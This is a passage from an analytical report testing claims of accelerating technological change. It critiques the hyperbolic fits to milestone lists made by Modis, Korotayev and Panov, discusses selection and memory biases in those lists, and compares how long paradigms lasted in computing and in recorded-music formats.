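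Modis again fitted a bell-shaped curve, this time to the 13 intervals. The curve puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052, depending on which version of the dates he uses, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. He suggests the next milestone could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

The new curve fits closely, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would mean that the curve passes through every point. But Modis acknowledges that the forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones, and the curve has three adjustable constants.

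The predicted peak has also moved. The 2002 curve peaked around 1990, with a shortest interval of 38 years. The new curve peaks between the internet and AI, with a shortest interval of about 27 years. The peak of a fitted logistic curve often moves like this when the data stop near the top, because a small change in the last few points shifts the ceiling. If another milestone arrived in 2035, a new fit would probably put the peak even later.

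### Korotayev's curve

Korotayev went back to Modis's original list, without the Big Bang, and converted each interval to a rate. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov had treated a list of his own in the same way in 2003. Korotayev then searched for the end date that gave the best fit, and found

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

where $y$ is the number of milestones per year and $t$ is the date. This is hyperbolic growth that becomes infinite in 2029. When Korotayev allowed the denominator to be raised to any power, the best power was 1.003, which is practically the same as 1. The R² was 0.999. He concludes that Kurzweil was wrong to call the acceleration on his own chart exponential.

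Under the formula, the interval from any date to the next milestone is the time left before 2029 divided by 2.054, or slightly less than half that time.

This curve is about the best support for Kurzweil's claim. In 2001 the curve had 28 years left, so the rate would double after half of those, 14 years, which is close to his "approximately every decade". In 1901 doubling would have taken 64 years, so the acceleration itself speeds up, as he says. But the interval between milestones in 2001 would have been about 14 years, and Kurzweil wrote that paradigm shifts were by then taking only a few years.

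The formula can also be compared with the individual intervals in Modis's original list.

| Milestone | Year | Actual interval to the next | Interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero invented, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 years | 715 years |
| Renaissance | 1461 | 314 years | 277 years |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 years | 124 years |
| Modern physics | 1900 | 50 years | 63 years |
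| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 years | 38 years |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 years, if AI in 2023 is next | 17 years |

By the formula, the first milestone after 1995 should have come 16.6 years later, in about 2012, followed by others in about 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts one milestone since 1995 instead of four.

Dating AI from 2012, when deep neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images, would make the first forecast exactly right. To be consistent, though, the internet would then have to be dated from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET began running, which would make the interval 43 years.

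A curve with an R² of 0.999 could fit this well and still miss by eleven years on its first test because the regression uses logarithms. The intervals in the list range from 6 billion years down to 45 years, and on a scale that covers eight powers of ten, a prediction can be wrong by a factor of two and still lie very close to the line. The R² shows that the general trend over billions of years is close to hyperbolic, but not that the formula can predict the next milestone to within a decade.

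### How firm is the end date?

A second list, compiled by Panov, persuaded Korotayev to take the curve seriously. Korotayev had many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones, and says he had serious doubts when he first saw both Modis's and Panov's calculations. Panov's list has 20 events, which he calls phase transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* compares the two lists in detail. Modis and Panov worked independently and shared no sources. Only the origin of life has practically the same name and date in both lists.

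Yet Panov's list gives almost the same curve, 1.886/(2027 − *t*), with an equally high R². Korotayev takes this as a sign of a real regularity in the development of life and civilization.

The two lists' agreement on the general shape is impressive, but their agreement on the date is less so because it depends on using the same method for both. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted the lists with the curve tied to the last observed interval in each and obtained end dates of 2058 and 2016. The first date is 20 years too late because they counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000.

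| List | Who fitted the curve | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, exponential fit | about 2020 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues, corrected | 2038, give or take 18 years |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016, give or take 3 years |

The method also affects the date of the next milestone. Bellina and colleagues worked forward from the last observed interval one milestone at a time, instead of reading the interval off a curve through the whole list. After the same 20-year correction, this puts the next two milestones after 1995 in 2025 and 2045. The first is two years from Modis's date for AI, and the second is five years before his forecast for the next milestone. The same list and general type of curve can therefore give either 2012 or 2025 for the first milestone after 1995.

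Bellina and colleagues argue that a model that moves in steps like this never reaches a singularity, because it can keep producing dates after the supposed end. But in their calculation each interval is about a third shorter than the last, so the dates still converge on a later end date, around 2083.

### A turning point?

Korotayev reads the 2029 end date as a sign that the trend must break around then, and does not expect an explosion of progress. He thinks development has already begun to slow.

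His main argument is an analogy with world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola since AD 1 and would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date they called "Doomsday". But from the early 1970s, population fell further and further behind the hyperbola and began to look more like a logistic curve. The milestone curve has the same form and nearly the same end date, so Korotayev expects that it broke in a similar way, also some decades before its end date.

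In his 2025 paper, Modis says that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in his milestone curve. He suggests that a newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing new ideas, but adds that the match does not prove a causal link.

Korotayev is right that a hyperbola cannot continue up to its end date, but the curve contains no turning point, so we cannot use it to predict when the trend will break or what will follow. Bellina and colleagues make the same objection. They conclude that the end date has practically nothing to do with a slowdown, because their models leave out the limits, such as scarce resources, that would cause one.

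Researchers could watch the population growth rate fall year by year, but the milestone lists contain only two intervals since 1950. Both are longer than Korotayev's formula predicts (45 years rather than the predicted 38, and 28 rather than 17), as one would expect if the acceleration had weakened. But the second interval is shorter than the first, so intervals between milestones had not yet begun to lengthen by 2023.

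## Could the shrinking come from the way the lists are made?

People who compile milestone lists know more about the last century than about the one before, and far more than about the Stone Age, so their milestones could crowd towards the present even if history had moved at a steady pace. Two of the people who raised this objection, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Theodore Modis, had found the crowding in their own lists.

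### Memory

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the German computer scientist Schmidhuber set an end date of 2040 and counted back from it in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the number of lifetimes each time. Near each date, within about 10% of the time between that date and 2040, he found the subject of a major chapter in the history books.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | What Schmidhuber places there |
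|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, printing in Europe |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity |
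| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the series runs out in 2040.

Schmidhuber then advised his readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the end date, so he might have picked the events that fitted and ignored the rest. He also suspected a more general cause, which is that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as many pages as the period from four to eight. If each period gets one headline event, the intervals between those events will halve towards the present, whatever happened in history.

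By this reasoning, people in earlier centuries should also have seen history speeding up towards their own time. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at European printing, which began around 1444, Columbus's arrival in America 48 years later, and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next ones would be 12, 6 and 3 years, and the series would converge around 1540.

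Modis (2012) raised the same doubt about his own data in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Someone had told him that his list should include Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He conceded that fading memory alone was enough to explain why his milestones crowd together. He later wrote that the book's editor had objected vehemently to this passage.

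In his 2025 paper, Modis gives two answers to this. If a list contains only a handful of the most important events, people are unlikely to have forgotten any of them. And his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough to be well recorded. He adds that people recognized the importance of the internet and AI at once, and that of nuclear energy before it existed.

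He is right about outright forgetting, since historians would know of an industrial revolution in the 1600s if there had been one. But his answer supports his forecasts better than it supports the acceleration. Most of the shrinking in his list, from an interval of 400,000 years to one of about 300, took place before or during the Renaissance, so the six recent milestones can't support it.

It also doesn't deal with the opposite mistake, overrating recent events. In Modis's newer list, social media shares a milestone with AI. Schmidhuber's entry for 2000 includes a mathematical theory of universal AI, though it leaves open whether later generations would count it. Twenty years on, few historians would rank that theory with the personal computer. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, acknowledged that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term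 significance.

### The geometry of the charts

Take four events that happened 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago. The gap after the first is 1,000 years, the gap after the second is 500, and the gap after the third is 250. Each gap is half the age of the event before it. The rate of events, which is one divided by the gap, is therefore 2 divided by the age. If the present is the year 2000 and $t$ is the date of the event,

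$$y = \frac{2}{2000 - t}$$

Korotayev fitted the curve 2.054/(2029 − *t*) to Modis's milestones. The two formulas are almost the same apart from the end date, and a habit of choosing events whose ages double is enough to produce the first one.

The ages don't have to double exactly. If each event is $r$ times as old as the next, the gap is the age multiplied by $(r-1)/r$, so

$$y = \frac{r}{r-1} \cdot \frac{1}{\text{age}}$$

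The first fraction is 2 when $r$ = 2 and 1.5 when $r$ = 3. The numerator in Korotayev's formula therefore measures how finely the compiler divided the past. Modis and Panov covered similar spans of time with 27 and 20 events, so their similar numbers (2.054 and 1.886) are not surprising.

That leaves the end date of 2029 instead of 2000, which only the most recent milestones can affect. For an event 10,000 years ago, moving the end date by 29 years changes the time between the event and the end date by 0.3%.

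Almost any list of events would have a high R² on this test, so Korotayev's 0.999 is not strong evidence for his curve. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, so only old events can have long gaps after them. Suppose someone chose events at random, requiring only that each be between 1.5 and 5 times as old as the next. If their ages spanned eight powers of ten, a plot of rate against age would still have an R² of about 0.998.

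Large errors in individual dates hardly show on this scale either, so a straight line is fairly easy to get, as Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out. Modis's early list dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago and his 2025 list dates it to 700,000, yet the early milestones still follow a smooth trend.

The names of the events don't affect the curve. In his 2012 chapter, Modis dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. Korotayev lists the two the other way round, which is more accurate historically, but the curve is the same.

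Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of *The Singularity Is Near*, had already complained that Kurzweil used R² as a stamp of quality on his exponential fits. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one have a perfect correlation, although one would be a terrible description of the other. Modis recommends adding up the squared differences between curve and data, or using a chi-squared test. He also remarks that Kurzweil criticizes people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper, and then does the same on logarithmic paper. (By his own account, Modis got fed up with the 650-page book around page 150 and stopped reading.)

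### Why the explosion always seems to be now

The same geometry explains an odd result in Washington Monthly. Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart to 2005 and found major inventions arriving about a week apart, so he asked why the Singularity was still forty years away rather than imminent. If each gap is half the age of the event before it, an event two weeks ago should be followed by another one week later. Extending such a chart to the present would give this answer in any year.

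The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a broader conclusion from Drum's chart in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown the explosion happening then. He also describes drawings by Philip Winston of a curve that appears to become vertical in 30 years' time. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years and redraws it to fit the page, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the new end of the curve looks vertical. Kelly calls the Singularity a mirage that moves with the observer.

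Kelly is right about exponential growth, which looks the same from every point on the curve. He is also right about any chart that measures age from the present, because that makes the present the end date by construction. Korotayev's hyperbola is different because he estimated its end date from the data. If the acceleration is real, someone fitting the curve in 1800 should also have found a date near 2029.

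Cutting off Modis's list at 1800 would not test Kelly's claim, which is about the list Franklin would have written, with the events that seemed important in his day. If the events' ages, counted back from 2000, keep doubling, the gaps between the older events still shrink toward 2000 after the recent ones are removed, because the person who chose them lived around 2000. Henry Adams is at least one real example of someone who placed the end of an accelerating history close to his own time. In 1909, he expected thought to reach its limit in 1921.

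### Bins, importance and changing units

Even a compiler who knew the past perfectly could create an apparent acceleration by the way he grouped events. Suppose one important event had occurred every ten years for the last 12,800 years. If he sorted the events into bins covering 100 to 200 years ago, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and so on, and replaced each bin with a single milestone at its midpoint, the milestones would fall 150, 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400, 4,800 and 9,600 years ago. Each gap between milestones would be half the age of the older one, as in the published hyperbola, even though the events were evenly spaced.

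Modis's bins widen in this way too, but he drew them around clusters in the data, so the milestones are not purely a product of the bins. Still, wide bins merge events that narrow bins would keep apart. His Renaissance milestone combines the printing press with the scientific method, which came at least 150 years later, while the transistor and the internet, 45 years apart, are separate milestones. The 2025 list places the First World War in a cluster of 19 events and dates the whole cluster to 1896, the average of their dates.

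Modis assumed that the events were equally important without measuring their importance. If compilers accept less important events for recent times, the intervals between events shrink and the calculated complexity rises, even if the world is changing at the same speed.

Earthquake records have a similar problem. Magnitude 7 earthquakes are roughly ten times as common as magnitude 8. Historians know about only the most destructive ancient earthquakes, while modern instruments detect nearly all earthquakes. The number of known earthquakes therefore rises steeply towards the present, even though earthquakes have not become more frequent. Seismologists can correct for this by counting only earthquakes above a fixed magnitude, but there is no such scale for the importance of historical events.

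Averaging many people's lists would help if the lists were independent and covered the same period. Modis explains in his review that his data fell short of this. Only Carl Sagan's list came with dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to modern times. Boyer's list covered the same span without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He had already seen the other twelve lists, and says they heavily biased both his guesses and the dates he gave Boyer's events. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Most of the remaining lists covered only the period their authors specialized in, so an event's weight depended partly on how many specialists worked on its period.

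According to Modis, Kurzweil used these data without checking them or estimating their errors. Kurzweil also counted Modis's merged list as a separate source, though it was an average of thirteen of the other lists, and claimed support from 15 independent sources.

The kind of event also changes within a list. Modis's original list moves from plate tectonics to flowering plants, then cities, and eventually the transistor. Tsirel (2020), in the Russian-language article *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз*, argues that geological events do not belong in such a series, because geological change has no definite direction and its relations with biological evolution are complicated.

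Even the biological part of the list is slanted toward humans. From about 55 million years ago, it follows one branch of the tree of life, with the first primates, the first humanoids, the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans. An equally thorough list of events in the ancestry of cattle would probably also show them crowding together as modern cows appeared. Modis admits that he studied the universe from a human standpoint, and defends this by saying "the human point of view is all that counts".

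The intervals still shrink without geological and biological events. Modis's 2025 list starts with the domestication of fire, and its intervals fall from 400,000 years to 28. So mixing geology and biology with technology can't fully explain the shrinking. But anyone compiling a list from fire to AI still has a great deal of choice about which events to include.

Schmidhuber's shorter list of breakthroughs in computing shows how much that choice can matter within a single field. He starts with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623, then takes Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s and early 1940s, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The intervals are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, which pointed to another breakthrough by about 2015. He left out the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, to transistors and then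 to integrated circuits, because he considered them predictable, incremental progress. If he had included these changes, which an engineer would call paradigm shifts, the intervals would no longer have halved each time.

### Do independent lists and world population rule this out?

In reply to doubts about the lists, Korotayev says that Modis and Panov reached nearly the same curve without sharing a source. Modis relied on English-language works, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works and nine more were translations into Russian. Korotayev also stresses how little the lists overlap. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and the two sets are only weakly related.

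The two lists give the same curve from quite different events. This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but it counts against the idea that particular turning points produced the curve, because two careful compilers should then have found mostly the same ones. The agreement between the lists fits two explanations. Both men may have divided the past into stretches that get longer the further back they go, which would give the same curve even from different events. Or change may have sped up so generally that any reasonable selection of events would show it.

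World population is better evidence, because no historian chose it as a milestone. Estimates for ancient times are rough, but the growth was certainly real, and for many centuries it was close to hyperbolic. Nor does the population curve have Kelly's problem of an end date that is always now. Von Foerster's "Doomsday" of 13 November 2026 was 66 years away when he and his colleagues calculated it. (World population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.)

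Korotayev connects population to the milestones through a feedback loop in which more people means more inventors, whose inventions allow the world to support more people. Korotayev (2022) cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew about 2.8 times between each pair of revolutions on the human part of Panov's list. Panov had found that each interval was shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.67. The two factors are close enough to look like independent confirmation.

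But they have to be close if the two curves have the same form and the same end date. On the population curve

$$N = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

the number of people $N$ rises 2.7 times whenever the time left before $T$ falls to 1/2.7 of what it was. If milestones are spaced so that the time left also falls by this factor from one to the next, population must grow 2.7 times between them, whether or not people had anything to do with it. Fomin's result therefore adds nothing to the coincidence of the end dates, which are 2027 for population and 2027 and 2029 for the two lists. That coincidence is itself fairly weak, because other ways of fitting the same lists put the end anywhere from 2004 to 2038.

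Korotayev also concludes that the rate of milestones should be proportional to population. Population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to about 5.7 billion in 1995, so the interval between milestones should have fallen from 45 years to about 20. If AI in 2023 is the next milestone, it fell to 28 years. The prediction is right about the direction and not far off on the size, but a single interval is weak evidence.

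If the population explanation is correct, at least some of the acceleration is real. Milestones would have come more often because there were more people to produce them, even if individuals were no more inventive and no technology lost its leading place any sooner.

### Telling the two apart

The most direct test would use old lists, such as chronologies and encyclopaedias from 1700, 1800 and 1900. Korotayev's formula implies that milestones around 1800 should have come about 111 years apart. If memory produces the pattern, a writer in 1800 would instead have named important events from roughly 100, 50 and 25 years earlier. Researchers could calculate an end date from each list. These dates should all fall near 2030 if the acceleration is real, or soon after each list was published if it comes from memory. End dates that moved later, but more slowly than the publication dates, would suggest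 a mixture of the two.

Lists that are a few decades old can also be tested against later events. Schmidhuber's 2006 list placed a turning point at about 2020, and modern AI is a reasonable match. The next two are due in 2030 and 2035. This test is weaker than it looks, because the people deciding what counts as a turning point will again be judging events from their own time.

A selection rule fixed in advance would reduce that problem. For example, a researcher might count every energy source that came to supply a tenth of the world's energy and accept whatever dates resulted. The rule has to measure importance without using the interval to the next event, and it has to be as easy to apply to 1700 as to 2020.

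Finally, every event should be of the same type. The best candidates are successive technologies that do the same job in one industry, such as the engines in airliners or the switches in computers. Historians still have to decide what counts as a new technology, but they can often use sales and production figures to determine when it overtook the old one.

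## Within one industry, does each technology last less time than the one before?

Computing is Kurzweil's main example of successive technologies that do the same job. In his 2001 essay, he charts the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and sorts them into five paradigms. The first was electromechanical machines, such as those that tabulated the 1890 US census. Relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) came next, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

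Kurzweil gives only scattered dates for the five paradigms. The Yale economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and dated the technologies behind them in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). The lengths and intervals below are the differences between his dates.

| Technology | Dates | Length | Interval to next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | about 1623–1945 | 322 years | 279 years |
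| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | 48 years | 37 years |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | 19 years | 14 years |
| Transistors | 1956–1979 | 23 years | 15 years |
| Microprocessors | 1971–present | at least 55 years | at least 55 years |

The last entry differs slightly from Kurzweil's. A microprocessor is a complete processor on one integrated circuit, so it arrived some years after the integrated circuit.

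The lifetimes of the early computing technologies fell from three centuries to five years. Vacuum tubes then lasted 19 years, transistors 23, and microprocessors 55 so far. A historian extrapolating from the early technologies in 1944 could have wrongly concluded that computing paradigms would soon last only months. The intervals between starting dates also stopped shrinking in the 1940s and have lengthened since.

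Some of the early shortening comes from the choice of dates. Nordhaus counted only 53 calculating machines built by 1800, and sales did not rise sharply until the 1890s. If the mechanical paradigm starts with the keyboard calculators that Dorr Felt and William Burroughs designed in 1884 and 1885, it lasted about 60 years instead of 322.

Relays are also a doubtful case. Kurzweil's example, the British Second World War codebreaking machine Robinson, also used vacuum tubes. Harvard finished a large relay computer, the Mark II, in 1947, three years after Nordhaus's end date for relays. If relays were only a wartime stopgap and are left out, the interval before vacuum tubes becomes 40 years, and the later intervals are 14, 15 and at least 55 years.

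Nordhaus's end dates also fall after the technologies lost the lead, because people kept using older machines for a while. Using the earlier dates would shorten the finished lifetimes but not the current one, widening the gap between them further.

Paradigms would have changed much faster under Kurzweil's rule. If the 15-year interval that began in 1956 had halved every decade, the next would have lasted about five years, and a successor to the microprocessor would have appeared around 1976. On the charitable reading, with slower halving in mid-century, the next interval would have lasted nine years, until around 1980. Even a steady interval of 15 years would have brought three new paradigms by 2016.

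### The forecast for 2019

Kurzweil knew that the integrated circuit had already lasted a long time. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end "no later than the year 2019". He thought the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide by then, and chipmakers would have reached the limits of photolithography, the method of printing circuits with light. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over as the sixth paradigm.

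He dates the integrated circuit to about 1958, so this forecast gave it a lifetime of up to 61 years. That is longer than Nordhaus's lifetimes for relays, vacuum tubes and transistors combined. Even if the forecast had been exactly right, it would have contradicted the idea that each computing paradigm lasts less time than the one before.

The integrated circuit did not end in 2019. Chipmakers still print transistors on silicon with light, and the gate that switches a transistor on and off is still dozens of atoms long. (Names such as "3 nanometres" for a generation of chips no longer describe the size of any particular part.)

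Progress has slowed, though. Nvidia's V100 processor of 2017 had 21 billion transistors. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the V100, with 104 billion transistors apiece. The number of transistors on a piece of silicon that size therefore grew fivefold in seven years, doubling about every three years. Kurzweil defined Moore's law as a doubling every two years, so he was right to expect the pace to slow. But nothing has replaced this paradigm, which can stay in the lead even while it improves more slowly.

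Chips have also become partly three-dimensional, as he predicted. In 2013 Samsung began mass-producing flash memory with many layers of storage cells, and manufacturers now stack memory chips beside the processors used for AI. Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon chips among the possible successors to the integrated circuit, so someone could argue that the sixth paradigm started in 2013. That would put 55 years between the integrated circuit and its successor, five times the interval between the transistor and the integrated circuit.

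### Do graphics processors or new chip generations count?

A defender of Kurzweil could say that computing has had several paradigm shifts since 1971 and that the microprocessor is too broad a category to reveal them. The best candidate is the graphics processor, which does thousands of simple calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions quickly. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images, but in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made them much easier to use for other work. They later became the standard hardware for training AI.

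Graphics processors pass Dosi's test at least in part, because their designers work on different problems, such as dividing a calculation into thousands of pieces and supplying them all with data. But if they count as a paradigm, the intervals between paradigms grew. The microprocessor arrived 15 years after transistor computers, and general computing on graphics processors 36 years after the microprocessor.

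New generations of chips arrive much more often, but they have come every two or three years for decades. If each generation is a paradigm, paradigms in computing are short but not getting shorter.

| What counts as a new paradigm | Starting dates | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of switch | 1939, 1942, 1956 | 3, 14, at least 70 years |
| A new kind of processor | 1956, 1971 | 15, at least 55 years |
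| The same, with graphics processors | 1956, 1971, 2007 | 15, 36, at least 19 years |
| A new shape of transistor | 1959, 2012, 2022 | 53, 10, at least 4 years |
| A new generation of chips | every few years | 2 to 3 years throughout |

Only the shape of the transistor shows a sharp fall in the time between one technology and the next. Chipmakers used flat transistors for 53 years, from 1959 until Intel began selling chips with raised, fin-shaped ones in 2012. Ten years later, in 2022, Samsung started production of a design in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current.

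But this series leaves out earlier changes that were at least as large. Around 1970, manufacturers began moving from current-controlled bipolar transistors to voltage-controlled MOS transistors. By the mid-1980s they were moving to CMOS, a way of pairing MOS transistors that uses much less power. With these two changes included, the intervals are roughly 11, 15, 27 and 10 years. Kurzweil treats CMOS as an improvement within the integrated-circuit paradigm, and by that standard a fin-shaped transistor would hardly count as a new paradigm.

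How long a computing paradigm lasts therefore depends on the level chosen, but on most levels paradigms don't get shorter. A strong acceleration appears only if one counts kinds of switch before 1971 and generations of chips afterwards.

### Did computers improve faster and faster?

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration in computing is mostly about the improvement rate. On his chart, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this curve to the data:

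$$C(t) = 10^{\,6 \,\times\, 3.4^{(t-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

Here $C$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and $t$ is the year. The doubling time follows from the slope of the exponent:

$$D(t) = \frac{4.1}{3.4^{(t-1900)/100}} \text{ years}$$

On this curve, computing's doubling time was 3.6 years in 1910, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2001, and it should be about ten and a half months by 2026. The doubling time takes 57 years to halve, so even computing's rate of improvement accelerates far more slowly than a paradigm-shift rate that doubles every decade.

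Kurzweil also put his argument about better tools and growing budgets into an equation. If $W$ is engineers' knowledge of how to build computers, which he takes to be proportional to computer power, and $N$ is spending, which grows exponentially, then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,N\,W$$

where $c$ is a constant. The proportional growth rate of knowledge is $cN$, so it rises exponentially along with spending. The model contains no paradigms at all. It would give the same shrinking doubling times if engineers had improved one kind of computer throughout the century.

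Nordhaus measured improvement over a longer period and with more machines. He defined computer power as how many times per second a machine could perform a standard set of calculations, relative to a person working by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He had to rely mainly on the speed of addition for the oldest machines, but used benchmark programs that test a range of tasks for recent ones.

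By this measure, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945, and the rates convert to the following halving times.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic rate) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
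| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

In Nordhaus's data, the rate of progress before 1945 is indistinguishable from zero. The rate then jumped, most likely in 1944, around the time of the first electronic computers. It slowed over the next forty years before jumping again in the mid-1980s.

New paradigms explain at most part of this pattern. The first jump came with vacuum tubes, as Kurzweil's theory would predict. The second came about fourteen years into the microprocessor's lifetime, when no new technology had replaced it. The slowest decade since the war began soon after the microprocessor appeared. Nordhaus could not determine when or why that slowdown began, because another of his methods put its start in the 1960s.

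These rates also depend on the benchmark. When Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, one showed performance per dollar improving by 38% a year and the other by 24%. The small slowdown after 1995 could therefore be a measurement error, but the change in the mid-1980s is too large to dismiss as one.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the first half of the twentieth century. Kurzweil has performance per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, which would multiply it by about 10,000. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply a factor of about 12. The gap may be partly because Nordhaus includes operating costs and Kurzweil focuses on famous machines. Nordhaus also warns that his estimates before 1945 may contain large errors, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand to match Kurzweil's.

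The more general idea that computing's growth rate rose over the long run has better support. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy et al., 2011) tested six long series on data storage, communication and computing speed, most of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six fit faster-than-exponential growth but not a steady exponential. However, a series that was nearly flat until 1944 and grew exponentially afterwards would also fail a test for one steady exponential, so rejecting that curve doesn't show that doubling times kept falling after the war.

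Energy efficiency shows a steadier trend. The number of calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour doubled about every year and a half from 1946 until the late 2000s. Desktop computers after 1981 improved at about the same pace. Gains were fastest in the vacuum-tube era and during the change from tubes to transistors, and slower while computers used separate transistors.

The doubling time for computing per dollar appears to have lengthened since 2005. Kurzweil's equation implies an average of about twelve months between 2005 and 2023, but his own later figures give sixteen. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and about every two years for the models that AI researchers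 typically used.

Kurzweil's and Epoch's figures cover different machines and different kinds of calculation, so it isn't surprising that they differ. But neither gives a doubling time under a year. For most of this period, the leading paradigm stayed the same while its rate of improvement rose and then fell, so we can't infer how long a paradigm will last from how fast it improves.

### Formats for recorded music

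Recorded music is a useful comparison because the industry reports revenue by format. In *Killer Technologies*, Coccia (2019) used figures from the Recording Industry Association of America to date the start, peak and end of each format's revenue in the United States. He found that 8-track tapes lasted 17 years, cassettes 41 and CDs 35, an average of 31 years.

A year later, *Cyclical Phenomena in Technological Change* (Coccia, 2020) added vinyl records, which raised the average by half, to about 46 years. An average this sensitive to one format is a poor guide to how long the next will last, and the order of the formats is more informative.

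| Format | Start | Peak | End | Full cycle | Year successor earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl | 1930 | 1979 | 2019 | 89 years | about 1983 |
| Cassette | 1964 | 1990 | 2005 | 41 years | 1991 |
| 8-track | 1965 | 1978 | 1982 | 17 years | 1980 |
| CD | 1983 | 2001 | 2018 | 35 years | 2012 |
| Download | 2004 | 2012 | not yet | not yet known | 2015 |
| Streaming | 2005 | not yet | not yet | at least 21 years | not yet |

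The full cycles seem to offer some support for shortening. Without 8-track tapes, which never led the market, they fall from 89 years for vinyl to 41 and then 35. But vinyl's start and end dates are both unreliable. Coccia starts the cycle with a record that RCA launched in 1930, although the modern long-playing record dates from 1948. He ends it in 2019 because vinyl singles earned only $6.8 million that year, but sales of vinyl albums had recovered strongly by then, and in 2020 vinyl earned more than CDs in the United States.

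The CD had not quite ended either, as it still earned $698 million in 2018, about 7% of the market. Coccia's end dates mark when he judged a format to be nearly finished, and a small remaining market can move such a date by years.

The year a successor first earned more is a firmer end date and closer to this report's definition of a lifetime. Counting from 1948, vinyl lasted about 35 years before cassettes overtook it. Cassettes lasted 27 years, CDs 29 and downloads 11, while streaming has lasted at least 21. Someone measuring the trend in 2015 would have seen lifetimes fall from 29 years to 11, but streaming has already lasted nearly twice as long as downloads and still earns the most.

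Downloads and 8-track tapes may both have been short-lived because each had a close rival that started within a year of it. Coccia proposes a general law that a new technology destroys an old one faster when the two start close together. He has only two such pairs, which is too few to call it a law, but the explanation is plausible. It also doesn't depend on calendar time, since one pair dates from the 1960s and the other from the 2000s.

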